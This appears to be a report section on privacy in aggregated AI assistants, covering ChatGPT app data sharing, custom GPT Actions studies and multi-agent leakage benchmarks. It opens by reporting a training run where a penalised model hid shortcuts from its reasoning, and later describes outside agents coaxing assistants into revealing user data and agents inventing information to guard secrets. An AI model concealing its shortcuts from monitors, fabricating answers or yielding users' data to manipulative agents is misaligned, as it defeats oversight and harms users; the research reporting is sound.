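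*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) on a training run that applied a penalty to the model's reasoning. During training, words related to shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while features associated with shortcuts became 26% more common in the solutions. Someone who read only the reasoning would have thought that the model was taking fewer shortcuts when it was taking more. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run without the penalty, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the drop.

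Written reasoning is still useful evidence. Even at the end of Google's run, the model mentioned nearly two-thirds of its shortcuts. OpenAI's paper *CoT Monitoring* found that reading a model's reasoning can catch far more of this behaviour than watching only its actions and outputs, and that a weaker model, GPT-4o, could read the reasoning of a stronger one, o3-mini, for this purpose. Developers therefore have good reason to keep and read this reasoning, but they can't assume it is complete, especially if training has penalised what the model writes there.

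Google's result suggests a risk to test for in aggregated assistants. A developer who knows that people prefer a single voice might train an assistant not to mention other agents, and the assistant might then mention them less without calling them any less often. The result does not show that aggregated assistants hide which companies they consult, because it concerns shortcuts on training tasks, not conversations with users or calls to third-party agents. For the same reason, 36.4% is not an estimate of how often assistants misreport their work.

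The bank can answer some of the customer's questions without relying on the model's account. If she asks which lenders received her details, the bank can check the log of calls, which ordinary software can keep outside the model. If she asks why the assistant recommended one lender over another, the log can show that the model had both lenders' fees, but not whether the fees were the reason for the recommendation. If she asks why a lender refused her, the model has only the lender's reply, so any further reason it gives is a guess.

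## What do third-party apps receive in assistants in use today, and do users know?

ChatGPT is a widely used aggregated assistant. Its third-party agents, which OpenAI calls *apps*, link it to services such as Google Drive, Slack, Canva and Zillow. OpenAI publishes the terms on which it shares users' data, and several research teams have studied the apps.

*Confused ChatGPT* (Wang, Jha and Lin, 2026) describes how ChatGPT uses third-party apps. A user connects an app once and can then use it in all her conversations. She can ask for it by name, but the model can also select it as relevant to the conversation and call it without being asked. If she asks for a flight to Tokyo, ChatGPT can call a flight-booking app. If she then wants the departure in her calendar, it can pass the flight details to a calendar app. In this report's terms, ChatGPT uses selection before sending.

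The catalogue of apps grew from 122 in December 2025 to 888 by early May 2026, with 369 added in March. Both totals include 32 older apps that OpenAI made. A larger catalogue gives users many more developers to assess, most of whom they may never have heard of. It doesn't necessarily send any one person's data to more companies, because users decide which apps to connect.

### What ChatGPT can send to an app

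OpenAI's *Data sharing and privacy for apps in ChatGPT* lists what an app may receive:

| Information | When an app may receive it |
|---|---|
| Relevant parts of the conversation | When ChatGPT uses the app |
| Relevant memories, meaning facts ChatGPT has kept from earlier conversations | When Memory is on and the sharing is permitted |
| IP address, device or browser details, language, region, time zone | Depends on the app and how the user uses it |
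| Approximate location, which can include a city, rough coordinates or a postal code | Depends on the app and how the user uses it |
| Precise device location | Only if the user turns on location sharing |

Data from the conversation and from memories is the hardest to predict, because the app gets whatever counts as relevant. OpenAI's *Connected apps in ChatGPT* gives two examples involving Canva, a design service. If a user asks Canva to turn her ideas into a presentation, the app may use names and taglines from the conversation. If she asks for a flyer for her business, it may use a memory that she has a dog-walking business. She would probably welcome both, but in the second case the app receives a fact that she left out of her request and may have told ChatGPT months earlier for another reason. Someone asking a lender's app about a loan might object if the app received a memory about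 a recent illness.

In today's apps, the model chooses the values it passes to each function, as it did in an earlier generation of ChatGPT add-ons. The developer of such an add-on described each input the outside service accepted, such as the email address of the person making a booking. The model then extracted whatever seemed to fit that description from the user's words (Carrillo, Martin-Navarro and colleagues, 2026, *Personal Data Flows and Privacy Policy Traceability in Third-party LLM Apps*). A narrow description, such as "city", therefore limits what can leave the conversation, while a broad one, such as "the user's query", can let through anything the user typed.

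According to *Developers can now submit apps to ChatGPT* (2025), OpenAI requires developers to request only the information their apps need to work, a principle called data minimisation. It also reviews apps before publishing them. The rule limits what a developer may ask for, but the model still has to determine what is relevant in a particular conversation.

ChatGPT also receives information from apps and may pass it on. It can use this information when it writes a web search, and it may save some of it as a memory, although certain apps and sources block one or both. Taken together, OpenAI's terms seem to allow ChatGPT to save a fact from one app as a memory and share it with a second app in a later conversation, unless one of these restrictions applies. The maker of the first app would have no way of knowing, and the user might not notice.

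### Permissions and disconnecting

A user can choose how often ChatGPT asks before it uses an app. Depending on the app and account, the user can have ChatGPT always ask, or let it read, take low-risk actions, or take all actions without asking. The low-risk setting applies unless another setting overrides it. OpenAI warns that allowing all actions carries more risk, and it leaves that option out of the standard account-wide menu.

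These settings control when ChatGPT asks the user before using an app's access, but they don't change what the app can access. To remove that access, the user has to disconnect the app.

The settings distinguish between reading information and taking an action. This is a sensible way to prevent unwanted purchases or deleted files, but it is less useful for privacy, because a request to read something can also disclose information. An assistant has to send a hotel service a city and dates to look up rooms, and it may have to send the customer's income to look up loan rates. A customer who lets the assistant read without asking permission may not realize that each lookup also shares information.

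Disconnecting an app stops future access through that connection but doesn't undo earlier sharing. According to OpenAI, it doesn't automatically delete existing chats, saved files or memories that contain information from the app. Turning Memory off or deleting a conversation leaves the app connected, so a user who wants to withdraw completely has to take each step separately.

The app's maker handles whatever it received under its own terms and privacy policy, so she also has to ask the maker directly if she wants her income figure deleted. This may be awkward with apps that don't require her to sign in, since she may have no account with the maker.

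Companies can add custom apps, which OpenAI does not vet, to their own ChatGPT workspaces. OpenAI's *App Security Whitepaper* (2026) tells companies to treat any data sent to a custom app's server as shared externally. The reason is that the server runs outside OpenAI's systems. Developers also host the apps in the public catalogue on their own servers, so individuals would be wise to make the same assumption about those.

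In eligible business and education workspaces, authorised administrators can also obtain records that may include the request ChatGPT sent to an app and information about the app's response. Neither of OpenAI's two help pages describes similar access for personal accounts.

### What custom GPTs asked for in 2024

OpenAI's terms set out what apps may receive, but they don't show how much developers ask for. The most detailed measurements are of *custom GPTs*, versions of ChatGPT that anyone could set up for a purpose such as planning meals. A custom GPT could include *Actions*, which connected it to outside services.

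Wu, Jaff and colleagues (2025), in *An In-Depth Investigation of Data Collection in LLM App Ecosystems*, downloaded the public definitions of 119,274 custom GPTs in May 2024, mostly by following links from unofficial directories. Of these GPTs, 4.6% contained Actions, and together they used 4,592 different ones. Around 83% of the Actions came from a third party, meaning that the Action's web domain differed from the GPT's.

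Each Action came with written descriptions of the data it accepted, 40,261 in all. Developers described the same data in many ways and in several languages, so the researchers needed a common set of labels. They started with the data types that Android uses for phone apps, and three people revised these while labelling 1,000 descriptions by hand. GPT-4o then classified the rest, using the five most similar hand-labelled examples for each description. The researchers added new types for descriptions that fitted no existing type. When they checked 2,013 of the model's labels, about 92% had the right data type.

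The final list had 145 data types, such as email addresses, GPS coordinates and medical records. Half of the Actions collected at least five items, and a fifth collected ten or more. Third-party Actions collected only about 6% more items on average than those made by the GPT's own creator.

These counts don't show that the Actions collected too much, although Wu and colleagues call the collection excessive. The loan skill in the running example needs five pieces of information, so it would fall in the upper half of this distribution without breaking the principle of data minimisation. The study also relied mainly on descriptions and didn't run most of the Actions, so it measured what developers had set their Actions up to receive, not how often users supplied it.

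The evidence about passwords and keys is stronger, because OpenAI had banned developers from collecting them. Of the GPTs with Actions, 9.1% had at least one Action that collected a security credential. API keys, the codes that programs use to identify themselves to a service, were the most common. 6.1% of the GPTs collected them, and 0.7% collected passwords. Cax TaskPal, a task-management GPT, asked users to type their username and password into the chat. It said it needed them for OAuth, a standard way of signing in that exists largely so that people don't have to hand over their passwords like this.

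Some of this probably happened because creators were inexperienced. About 1.9% of the GPTs with Actions included one called OpenAI Profile, which did nothing useful inside ChatGPT. It was a sample from OpenAI's setup page that creators had apparently left in by accident. Another leftover sample connected to a fictional pet shop.

### How an advertiser received health details

Wu and colleagues also tried some GPTs themselves, and one trial shows how data can reach a company that has no part in the task. A GPT called Healthy Chef suggested recipes and diet plans. It contained Actions from Spoonacular, a recipe service, and Adzedek, an advertising service. When the researchers asked for a recipe, Spoonacular received the available ingredients and dietary preferences. Adzedek received the whole query, including details about the user's health.

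ChatGPT loaded the descriptions of both Actions into one shared context, along with the user's message, and the model filled in each Action's inputs from that text. Spoonacular's Action listed ingredients and preferences as inputs, and Adzedek's listed the query, so the model supplied them without either company having to break into anything.

Wu and colleagues call this *indirect exposure*. An advertiser got what the user wrote to a recipe assistant because its Action happened to share the context. The transfer fails both earlier tests. Finding a recipe didn't require giving the advertiser her health details, so the transfer breaks data minimisation. She gave those details to get advice about food, so sending them to an advertiser also goes against the terms on which she shared them.

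A second advertising service, AdIntelli, appeared in 3.5% of the GPTs with Actions. It collected each GPT's name, its description, and keywords about the conversation. Because it was present in many GPTs, it could have linked one person's conversations about different topics, such as travel and shopping. Wu and colleagues raise this as a risk but did not observe it.

Combinations like the one in Healthy Chef were uncommon. About 9% of the GPTs with Actions had more than one Action, and just over half of those connected to more than one online service. That is about 5% of the GPTs with Actions, or roughly one in 430 of all the GPTs in the study. But the study counted GPTs, not conversations, so a few popular ones could have exposed many people.

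A list of a GPT's Actions could also leave out some recipients. Zapier, a service that links other services, offered an Action that could run thousands of others, but only Zapier's name would appear on the list.

### What the privacy policies disclosed

OpenAI required every Action to link to a privacy policy, so Wu and colleagues checked whether the policies mentioned the data that the Actions collected. A language model picked out each policy's sentences about data collection, compared them with each type of data the Action collected, and labelled the disclosure. A disclosure was *clear* if the policy named the data and *vague* if it covered the data in broader terms. Other labels marked data that the policy omitted, made contradictory statements about, or wrongly described as not collected.

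The policies left out most types of data. Only 5.8% of Actions had a policy that covered everything they collected. The paper's abstract describes these Actions as clearly disclosing their practices, but the figure in the results section includes vague disclosures, so the share with fully clear policies must be smaller. Nearly half of all Actions had policies that covered more than half of the data they collected.

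The 5.8% figure is probably somewhat too low, because the method was stricter than a human reader. In a manual check of 625 items, about 13% of those it had flagged as problems were adequately disclosed. A single mistaken flag excludes an Action from the 5.8%. If each of the remaining Actions had only one flagged item, correcting these mistakes would raise the share to about 18%. Many will have had several, so the true figure is likely below 18%.

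Carrillo and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with a different method. They studied 5,286 GPTs with Actions, using data mainly from April 2024 and an existing collection, and trained their own classifier to recognise personal information. About 35% of the 44,102 inputs they examined could carry personal or sensitive information, and 15% of the corresponding policies disclosed it completely. Wu and colleagues looked at every kind of data, not only personal information, which may explain part of the difference between their 5.8% and Carrillo and colleagues' 15%.

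Many of the policies could not have informed anyone. Wu and colleagues examined the policy texts that appeared at least four times across Actions. A third were the policies of other services, such as GitHub or Google, and 27% were empty. About 4% consisted of a one-pixel image of the kind websites use to track visitors.

A careful user would also have had trouble finding the right policy. The policies belonged to the Actions, and OpenAI did not require one for the GPT as a whole. The interface didn't show which Actions a GPT contained. The person asking Healthy Chef for a recipe would have had to find out that Adzedek was involved before she could look up what it did with her data.

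### From custom GPTs to apps

These studies describe an earlier system. OpenAI launched apps in October 2025 and opened its app directory that December. In its help pages, OpenAI now recommends apps for connecting ChatGPT to outside services. Some of the problems from 2024 should be less common with apps, but others could be worse.

The main improvement is that the user connects each app herself. OpenAI says it then shows her what types of data the app may receive and the app's privacy policy. An advertiser can no longer receive her data unnoticed just because a GPT's creator added it, since she would have to connect the advertiser's app too. However, the maker of a recipe app could still forward her query to an advertiser from its own server, and neither she nor OpenAI could see this from the exchange with the app.

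OpenAI also reviews apps before publication, whereas its terms in 2024 allowed for unreviewed GPTs. Review should catch an app that asks for passwords in the chat. But the ban on collecting passwords already existed in 2024, so a rule alone is weak evidence of what developers do.

Apps may also expose more of a user's data than Actions did. A user had to open Healthy Chef to use its Actions, so the Actions received only what she typed there. An app she has connected is available in every conversation, and the model may call it even when she hasn't thought about it for weeks. The app may also receive the assistant's memories about her.

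Most recent measurements don't cover what apps ask for. For evidence of unnecessary sharing, *PromptPET* cites the 2024 crawl by Wu and colleagues. *Tracking Conversations* (Jazlan, Vekaria and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 current chatbots and found that 17 shared information with third parties, but through advertising and analytics trackers on their websites rather than through apps. Researchers could find out what today's apps ask for by repeating the 2024 method on the 888 apps in the catalogue.

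### What users think happens to their data

In *Users' Mental Models of Generative AI Chatbot Ecosystems*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) interviewed 21 people in the United States about where they thought their data went. Each participant used two chatbots to find a hotel room in New York, using a made-up identity the researchers supplied. ChatGPT searched through Expedia, a separate company, while Google's Gemini used Google Hotels. Participants stopped before submitting a booking, then drew a diagram of how their information had travelled, explaining it as they drew.

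The researchers sorted the drawings into four types, according to the part the chatbot played:

| Role of the chatbot | Where participants thought their data went | Gemini | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key player | To the chatbot, then to its parent company | 4 | 0 |
| Medium | To the chatbot, its parent company, then the hotel service | 4 | 0 |
| Representation | To the chatbot and parent company as one, then sometimes the hotel service | 4 | 0 |
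| Agent | To the chatbot, then straight to the hotel service | 9 | 21 |

With ChatGPT, every participant understood that Expedia received their information. They had seen Expedia's logo on the screen, and most people know what Expedia does. Google Hotels had an icon too, but most participants didn't notice it or thought it was part of Google.

However, all 21 left out OpenAI, which runs ChatGPT, and pictured the data passing through the chatbot to Expedia. Wang and colleagues consider all four types of drawing incomplete or inaccurate. Clearly labeling the third party apparently helped people see that Expedia received their data, but not that OpenAI did too.

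Participants also worried less about the arrangement with the outside company. Twenty of the 21 had privacy concerns about Gemini, but only five did about ChatGPT. This is surprising because earlier research had generally found that people trust a company's own services more than those of third parties. Wang and colleagues suggest that Google's closely connected products made it harder to see what was happening. One participant said of Gemini, "my information is going in the black box".

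There are other possible explanations. ChatGPT could not complete a booking at the time, so it sent participants to Expedia's website for the last step, whereas for Gemini the researchers showed them a screenshot of a completed booking. Six participants said ChatGPT didn't need a privacy notice because it hadn't asked them for anything sensitive. Expedia is also well known, and the study did not test how people would react to an app from an unfamiliar developer.

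The result therefore doesn't suggest that people would have noticed Adzedek in their recipe assistant, where no logo revealed its presence. It also doesn't show that they knew what Expedia received. The drawings traced which companies were involved, but a person can know that Expedia is involved without realising that an app may also get her approximate location or something she told the chatbot last month.

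Users can also overestimate what third parties see. *Privacy Perceptions of Custom GPTs by Users and Creators* (Ma, Maidhof and colleagues, 2025) found that some users thought the creators of custom GPTs could read their conversations even when the creators could not. Someone who believes this may withhold harmless information from one GPT and then share sensitive information with another that does send it elsewhere.

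Wang and colleagues asked people what notices and controls they would like. Most wanted a short, clear notice before the chatbot collected their details, for example when they began a booking. About half stressed that a notice should ask for their consent. Some wanted more regular reminders, such as a bar at the top of the screen whenever the chatbot was collecting data.

Participants also wanted control over their data after it had been shared. One wanted the system to delete their data automatically once a task was finished, and another wanted to see which companies had access and be able to delete the data at any time. ChatGPT partly meets the second request, because users can see and disconnect their apps, but disconnecting an app does not delete the data the company already holds.

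### Can consent at connection cover later sharing?

When a user connects an app, the screen can show her who the recipient is, what types of data it may receive and where to find its privacy policy. That is enough for some decisions, such as refusing the connection because she doesn't want a particular lender to know anything about her. She is also better off than users of custom GPTs in 2024, who could share data with a company without ever seeing its name.

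But users see the screen before they have the conversations it covers. Suppose a customer connects a credit card company's app in January to check her reward points. In June she tells ChatGPT that she has lost her job and asks how to manage her bills. The model calls the card app and includes her job loss in the request. On the January screen, OpenAI may have correctly told her that the app could receive relevant parts of her conversations. It could not have told her that these would include her job loss, because she hadn't lost her job yet and the model selects what is relevant only at the time of the request.

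The consent users give when they connect an app is most meaningful if the app takes a few specific inputs, and least meaningful if it can receive free text from the conversation. One of the sample Actions in the 2024 study fetched the weather and took only the name of a city. Its consent screen could have read "this app receives the name of a city," which would have covered nearly everything users needed to know and stayed true for every later request. Developers could make consent more informative by narrowing what their apps accept, without adding screens.

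Where an app does need free text, the assistant can ask again just before sending it and show the user the actual words, so she can judge whether they suit the recipient. Most people in Wang and colleagues' study wanted a notice at this point. ChatGPT's strictest setting partly does this by asking before every use of an app, but users have to choose it.

If an assistant asks for approval before every transfer, a user who plans a trip with several apps might face a dozen requests in one conversation, and she may soon start approving them without reading. The interview participants wanted precise control over their data, but they also wanted little disruption, which a prompt before every transfer would make difficult. Asking works even less well when the user is away. ChatGPT can run some tasks automatically, for example when a new email arrives, but a task that needs approval stops until she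 returns.

One compromise is to ask the user again only when a transfer is unusually sensitive or serves a new purpose. OpenAI already does something similar for plugins that let people trade assets through ChatGPT. Connecting an account or saving a permission does not authorise any trades, and the user has to confirm each one separately on a screen that the financial provider controls.

Personal data is harder to treat this way, because a sensitive disclosure may be harder to recognise than a trade. The assistant would have to notice that a job loss mentioned in passing is more sensitive than a preference for window seats, and that the customer didn't mean it for a card company. If the same model decides what to send and whether to ask first, one misjudgement could lead it to send sensitive data without asking. A separate rule that always requires consent before the assistant shares certain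 kinds of data, such as income or health, would be more predictable. A later section describes how a planner can enforce such a rule.

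## How much leaks when agents pass information to one another?

OpenAI's terms and the apps' privacy policies describe what an assistant may share. Researchers test what agents actually share by giving them invented personal records and a task, then checking their messages for information the task did not need. These tests have found frequent leaks, including with models released in 2026. The leak rates vary widely, partly because the studies count different things.

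### How researchers measure a leak

El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah (2026), in *AgentLeak*, turn data minimisation into a test that a program can run. Their definition has four parts:

- the *vault*, *V*, which is the set of private fields to protect;
- the *allowed set*, *A*, which is the part of *V* that the task needs;
- the *channels*, which are the places where data can appear, such as the final answer, messages between agents, shared memory and requests to outside tools;
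- a score, sim(*v*, *c*), for how closely the content of channel *c* matches field *v*, and a threshold, τ.

A leak occurs if any field *v* that is in *V* but not in *A* has sim(*v*, *c*) > τ in at least one channel.

Suppose a clinic's assistant has to book a follow-up appointment for a patient. The vault holds her name, preferred times, diagnosis, home address and Social Security number. Booking needs only her name and preferred times, so those two fields are the allowed set. The orchestrator asks a scheduling agent for a morning slot for her "diabetes follow-up", and the patient then reads that she has an appointment on Tuesday at 9:30. The run counts as a leak because the message to the scheduling agent reveals her diagnosis, even though the final answer reveals nothing outside the allowed set. If the orchestrator had written only "follow-up", the run would have passed.

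The real vaults in this benchmark are larger. They have a median of 29 fields, of which the task needs three. Two experts in the relevant field, such as healthcare compliance officers, rated every item in the vault. An item entered the allowed set only if both experts thought the task probably or definitely required it.

Software searches the channels for planted markers and for standard formats such as card numbers, while a language model looks for paraphrases. Of the 226 leaks that the paper sorts by type, 184 were paraphrases, such as a mention of treatment for diabetes instead of the diagnostic code.

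The language model missed 7.4% of leaks and wrongly flagged 4.8% of harmless passages when checked against human labels. El Yagoubi and colleagues call their leak rates lower bounds because of the misses. But the true rates could be lower, because false alarms raise the measured rates and a single one marks a whole run as leaking.

The test can also miss information that a recipient could infer. *MNC* (2026) points out that deleting the word "medical" from a scheduling request may not hide why someone is unavailable, because the pattern of times can reveal it. For example, a recipient might guess that someone who is never free on alternate Thursdays is having regular treatment.

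### Messages leak more than final answers

AgentLeak tests five models on 1,000 scenarios, divided equally among healthcare, finance, law and corporate work. Each model ran each scenario twice, once with a single agent and once with an orchestrator that delegates to a second agent. This produced 4,979 usable pairs of runs. The table gives the share of runs in which at least one unneeded field leaked.

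| Where the leak appeared | Single agent | Two agents |
|---|---|---|
| Final answer | 43.2% | 27.2% |
| Messages between agents | – | 68.8% |
| Shared memory | – | 46.7% |
| Any of these | 43.2% | 68.9% |

Adding a second agent reduced leaks in the final answers, though this may partly reflect differences in how the researchers worded the agents' instructions. It also created new places for data to leak. In 41.7% of runs, data leaked into a message or the shared memory but not into the final answer. The paper's abstract calls this 41.7% of violations, but the figure is a share of all runs. About 60% of the runs that leaked had no leak in the final answer, so checking only the final answers would have missed most of them.

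All five models leaked more often through messages between agents than through final answers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, leaking through messages in 28.1% of runs and through the final answer in 3.3%. GPT-4o leaked through messages in 76.8% of runs and through the final answer in 17.2%, and Mistral Large did so in 96.2% and 47.5%.

Half of the scenarios included an attack, such as a manipulated document, but the attacks had little effect on how often messages leaked. The rate was 69.3% in runs without an attack, 70.6% with a weak one and 66.3% with a strong one. Most leaks happened because agents passed on too much information during ordinary work.

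In a smaller test without attacks, systems built on four popular agent frameworks (toolkits for building such systems) leaked through messages in only 28% to 35% of runs. The paper attributes the gap between these rates and 68.8% to attacks, but attacks can't explain it if runs without them in the larger test leaked 69.3% of the time. The gap must then come from the choice of scenarios or some other part of the set-up.

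The amount that leaks can depend heavily on the framework. *When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel* (2026) ran the same data and rules through eight frameworks and found leak rates from 0.29% with Google's to 43.38% with AutoGen. A rate measured in one system therefore does not reliably predict the rate in another.

The models AgentLeak tested were also old by the time its experiments ended in January 2026, and its main results come from only two agents at a time. Its headline rates don't measure how much leaked, because a run that revealed one unneeded field counts the same as a run that revealed all of them.

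### Is unneeded sharing inside one company a leak?

All the agents in AgentLeak's main experiment belonged to one system, and the benchmark counts any unneeded sharing between them as a leak. El Yagoubi and colleagues distinguish three levels of seriousness: breaking a data minimisation rule, making a later breach more likely, and disclosing data to someone with no right to it. Their benchmark mainly measures the first, and they don't claim that every internal leak is a breach.

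Whether the first level matters by itself is debatable. The clinic's orchestrator and scheduling agent may run on the same server, under the same staff and security rules, and both may already have access to the patient's record. A message that mentions her diabetes might then reveal nothing new. But European data protection law requires data minimisation within an organisation too. Extra copies also add risk, because the message may end up in a log that is open to more people than the medical record is. The 68.8% figure is best understood as how often agents sent more than they needed to, not how often patients' privacy was breached.

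The objection is much weaker when the agents belong to different companies. If the clinic uses an outside scheduling service, another business learns from the same message that the patient has diabetes. The clinic can't take the message back or see what the service does with it.

One of AgentLeak's smaller tests, with 100 scenarios per model, comes closer to this case. The agents sent unneeded private data to external tools in 62% to 86% of scenarios, depending on the model, but their final answers contained almost none.

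A model might be more careful if it were told that it was writing to an outsider, but there is little evidence on this. The closest is from the same team. *The Interlocutor Effect* (El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah, 2026) gave four older models the same records and requests, changing only the description of the recipient and the format of the reply. In plain text, the models leaked 83.3% of the time to a human user and 94.8% of the time to an AI agent. In JSON, a structured data format, the rates were nearly equal, at 82.6% to a human user and 83.1% to an AI agent.

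These rates are high because the requests sought private data. In a version without such pressure, leaks occurred 12% of the time. The gap did not replicate in a follow-up test on Llama 3.3. With GPT-4o, describing the recipient as a human engineer had nearly the same effect as describing it as an AI agent, so the technical setting may matter more than whether the recipient is a machine. The study did not compare a company's own agents with someone else's.

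### When an outside agent asks for too much

*CONVERSE* (Gomaa, Salem and Abdelnabi, 2026) tested assistants against an agent with a different owner. The assistant works for a user and can look through her emails, calendar, and medical and financial records. The outside agent represents a travel, property or insurance provider. It helps with the user's task, such as planning a trip, while also trying to get something it shouldn't have.

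The benchmark has 12 fictional users and 864 attacks. 611 are attempts to get private information, and 253 are attempts to make the assistant act against the user's wishes, for example by cancelling her insurance. In the privacy attacks, which resemble ordinary business, the outside agent asks for more detail than the task needs, gives a plausible reason, and stops after a few attempts if the assistant resists. A privacy attack succeeds if the assistant reveals private details that the researchers marked in advance.

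| Assistant's model | Attacks that succeeded, travel | Attacks that succeeded, all three domains | Share of travel plan completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 88.5% | 84.7% | 96.6% |
| Grok 3 | 68.0% | – | 99.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 67.2% | – | 90.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.8% | 72.9% | 95.2% |
| o3-mini | 53.4% | 60.4% | 75.5% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 32.5% | – | 65.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 27.6% | 37.9% | 83.1% |

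Attacks succeeded most often on information that a provider needs only in part. For example, an estate agent needs to know that a buyer wants a guest room, but not which relatives visit, how often, or from which city. With Claude Sonnet 4, attacks on this kind of information succeeded 91% of the time in property and 94% in insurance. The rates were 78% and 83% for information that was related to the task but unnecessary, and 72% and 58% for unrelated information.

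Tests that sort whole fields into allowed and forbidden can miss oversharing, because the same fact can be appropriate in a general form and excessive in a detailed one. A lender may need to know that a customer earns enough for the loan without needing every payslip.

The assistants rarely questioned the outside agent's reasons. In the conversations that Gomaa and colleagues examined closely, the assistant accepted claims about "standard" requirements without asking who had set them, fetched the data and passed it on.

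These rates describe what a persistent, dishonest agent could obtain in a simulation. The study reports no leak rate for honest providers, and the models it tested date from 2024 and 2025. Still, an assistant that can't inspect an agent can't be sure whether the agent's requests are honest.

### When everyone cooperates

Leaks also occur between separately owned agents that are trying to help each other. *PAC-BENCH* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) contains 100 scenarios in which two agents with different owners, such as a software company and an AI service provider, work towards a shared goal. Each agent has a private memory and a rule about what it must not reveal. The goal might be a joint schedule, and the agents have 20 turns to produce it.

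The researchers tested every pairing of four models. When GPT-5.1 started the conversation, the agents completed the task in 71.3% of runs and followed their privacy rules in 74.0%, but they did both in only 54.3%. When one of the other three models started, the agents did both in 18.5% to 30.3% of runs. The agents broke a privacy rule in about a quarter to a third of these friendly collaborations, depending on which model started.

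The agents tended to break the rules early. In 720 runs with serious violations, about three-quarters of the first violations came within the first three turns. A safeguard that took several messages to detect a problem would have been too late to prevent most of these first violations.

Keeping secrets also led to wrong answers. In 35 of 100 failed tasks that the researchers examined, the agents had hidden details that their partner needed. In 41, an agent had changed or invented information because it could not reveal the real details. A customer who received a wrong date or price from an aggregated assistant could not tell that one agent had made it up to protect a secret.

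*PiSAs* (Gupta, Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues, 2026) covers a third arrangement, between an internal system and a set of separate companies. Colleagues share one system, so the agents do not have separate owners, but the users are not all entitled to see the same information. The benchmark has 265 scenarios, such as assigning work or deciding whether a patient can leave hospital. Each item of information has one label for whether the task needs it and another for which users may see it. With the second label, the benchmark can detect when information the task needs reaches the wrong person.

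None of the scenarios includes an attacker, and every task has a solution that leaks nothing. The researchers tested eight models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, and told them firmly to put privacy first. They compared three designs:

| Design | Unneeded items that leaked, average |
|---|---|
| One agent holds everyone's information | 36.8% |
| One agent per user, all messages go through an orchestrator | 26.4% |
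| One agent per user, agents talk directly | 19.0% |

These percentages are shares of items, whereas AgentLeak's are shares of runs, so they can't be compared directly. An item counts as leaked here if it leaked in any of three attempts, which raises the percentages.

With one agent per user, between 79.6% and 100% of runs failed, depending on the model and design. This standard is strict, because a run fails if the agents share even one unneeded item, show one item to the wrong user, or miss one item that the task needs.

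When Gupta and colleagues tested GPT-5.6 Sol as a single agent, it leaked unneeded facts that were purely personal only 0.2% of the time. It leaked private details attached to useful facts, such as the medical reason for an absence, 35.7% of the time, and facts that merely seemed relevant 42.9% of the time. In CONVERSE, by contrast, attackers often obtained information unrelated to the task. The studies used different models, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that a model can withhold plainly irrelevant information when working alone and still disclose it when another agent supplies a reason.

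When GPT-5.6 Sol's agents had both private and shared memory, they sent each other fewer messages and leaked fewer unneeded items through them. But the share of restricted items that reached a user who shouldn't have them rose from 14.9–28.0% to 35.6–50.0%, depending on the privacy instructions. Verdi also has shared memory, so it carries the same risk.

### Does it help to ask agents to be discreet?

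The simplest remedy is a *privacy prompt*, which tells the model to share only what the task needs. Several of these studies tested one. The first two rows of the table come from El Yagoubi and colleagues, who used scenarios without attacks, and the other two come from Gomaa and colleagues.

| What leaked | Who owns the agents | Ordinary prompt | Privacy prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers | One system | 48% | 19% |
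| Messages and shared memory | One system | 31% | 29% |
| Data sought by an outside agent, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Separate owners | 67.2% | 43.5% |
| Data sought by an outside agent, Gemini 2.5 Flash | Separate owners | 27.6% | 16.7% |

In AgentLeak, the prompt reduced leaks in the assistant's answers to users but hardly changed leaks in the messages between agents. An operator who checked only the answers would have thought the prompt worked well. In CONVERSE, a prompt reduced leaks from the assistant to another agent by more than a third with both models. That prompt told the assistant to consider first whether the task required the information. This may have helped, but the studies differ in too many ways to identify the cause.

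When Park and colleagues removed the privacy instructions that their agents normally received, the share of runs in which the agents kept to the rules fell by 14.3 percentage points. Asking the agents to reason about privacy step by step, in addition to giving them the normal instructions, did not consistently help.

Prompting each agent to track what the others know and believe may work better. *SOTOPIA-TOM* (YS, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested groups of three to five agents in 160 workplace scenarios. For example, an agent representing the personnel department might have to help plan redundancies without revealing who is on protected leave. The agents represent different roles, and the scenarios mainly concern who may know what, not which company owns which agent. With GPT-4o, the prompt reduced the rate of severe privacy violations from 9.9% to 2.7%. Even so, the best model in the study,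 GPT-5, scored only 62% on a combined measure of privacy and useful sharing.

Privacy prompts are worth using because they are easy to add and usually reduce leaks. But they still rely on the same model that might leak the data to decide whether to share it. None of these results would let a bank promise a customer that only the lender she chose will receive her income information. That guarantee would require a rule enforced outside the model.

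### Does privacy make agents less useful?

Agents that share less are likely to perform somewhat worse, because they have less information to work with. In PAC-BENCH, agents under privacy rules met a smaller share of each task's requirements than agents that could share freely, by 3 to 8 percentage points on average. The rate of completing the whole task fell by about 10 points when GPT-5.1 or Claude 4.5 Sonnet started the conversation, but rose slightly when Llama 3.3 or Qwen 3 did.

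Dividing information among agents can make their decisions less accurate. In PiSAs, Claude Fable 5.1 reached the correct decision 83.3% of the time as a single agent with all the information, and 71.1% of the time when each user had a separate agent and the agents talked directly to one another. GPT-6 Astra's accuracy fell from 76.3% to 41.9%. When El Yagoubi and colleagues prevented agents from sharing any sensitive data in 50 scenarios, task success dropped to between 35% and 65%, because some tasks required that data.

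Some of the leakage comes from poor judgement about what to share, and better judgement can improve both privacy and usefulness. In SOTOPIA-TOM, one prompt reduced GPT-4o's severe violations and raised its combined score from 15% to 40%.

Researchers disagree about whether more capable models inevitably leak more. In *Loose Lips*, Sharma, Hussain and colleagues (2026) tested seven openly available models on 4,410 two-agent conversations and found that the more capable models consistently leaked more. Leakage also rose by up to three times when conversations lengthened from one turn to six. They describe the link between capability and leakage as a structural feature of current systems.

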